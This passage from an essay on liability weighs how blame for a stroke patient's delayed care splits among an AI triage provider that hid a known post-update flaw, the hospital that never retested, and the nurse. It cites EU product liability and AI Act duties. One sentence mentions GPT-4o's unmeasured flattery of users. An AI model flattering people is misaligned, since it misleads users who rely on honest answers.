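Neither court had to decide who is responsible when a changed system hurts someone. Suppose the triage provider knew in February that retraining had lowered the urgency grades given to dizzy older patients, and told nobody. The hospital had a file of January notes but never reran them through the retrained system. In March a nurse accepts the system's low grade for a 78-year-old woman who is having a stroke, and she waits three hours for a doctor.

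The case against the provider is that it chose to release the update, knew about the problem, and could have warned every customer with one message, whereas each hospital would have had to discover the problem separately. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, supports this view. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects caused by updates under their control, even after the sale. Injured people do not have to prove negligence, but they must show that the product was defective and caused the harm. That is hard if nobody kept the January version, though courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence.

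If a provider were responsible only for problems it knew about, it would have a reason not to look for them. A provider that never measured accuracy by age group could truthfully say that it was unaware of any problem. OpenAI was in a similar position with GPT-4o's flattery, which none of its evaluations measured. A better rule would also hold the provider responsible for what it should have measured. For example, a triage provider should check accuracy for older patients.

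The hospital is responsible because it decided to let the assistant set the queue. It knows its own patients, while the provider may have thousands of customers whose patients differ. It could have rerun twenty old notes in an afternoon, and it would probably have noticed a consistent drop in the grades. The AI Act would also require it to monitor the assistant. If the provider alone had to pay for every error, hospitals would have less reason to test and monitor the assistants they use.

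But hospitals differ in what they can do, and independent ones in the US monitor their models much less often than those in larger systems. A fair standard would require even a small hospital to keep a file of old cases and run them through the model after a known update, but not to find a secret rule that affects hardly any of its requests.

There is also a case for holding the nurse responsible. She was the last person who could have prevented the delay, and she could see the patient. If the woman's face was drooping, the nurse should have moved her up the queue whatever grade the assistant gave. If nurses were never held responsible, they might accept the grades without looking at patients. But she should not be held responsible for the change in the assistant, because she had no way of knowing about it. Blaming her for it would not protect the next patient, and could discourage other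 nurses from reporting odd grades. Such reports led Michigan's hospital to pause its sepsis alerts.

On these facts the provider should bear most of the responsibility for the delay, because it knew about the problem and kept quiet, and the hospital should bear some for not testing. The hospital's share would grow if the provider had warned it in February and it had ignored the warning. The balance would shift again if the hospital had put a clear message on the triage screen and the nurse had had time to act on it.

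If a warning transfers responsibility, every party has a reason to pass on information, but also a reason to pass it on carelessly. A provider could mention a change deep in a document of several hundred pages and claim to have told its customers, and a hospital could forward the document to its nurses. A warning should transfer responsibility only if the recipient could realistically have understood it and acted on it.
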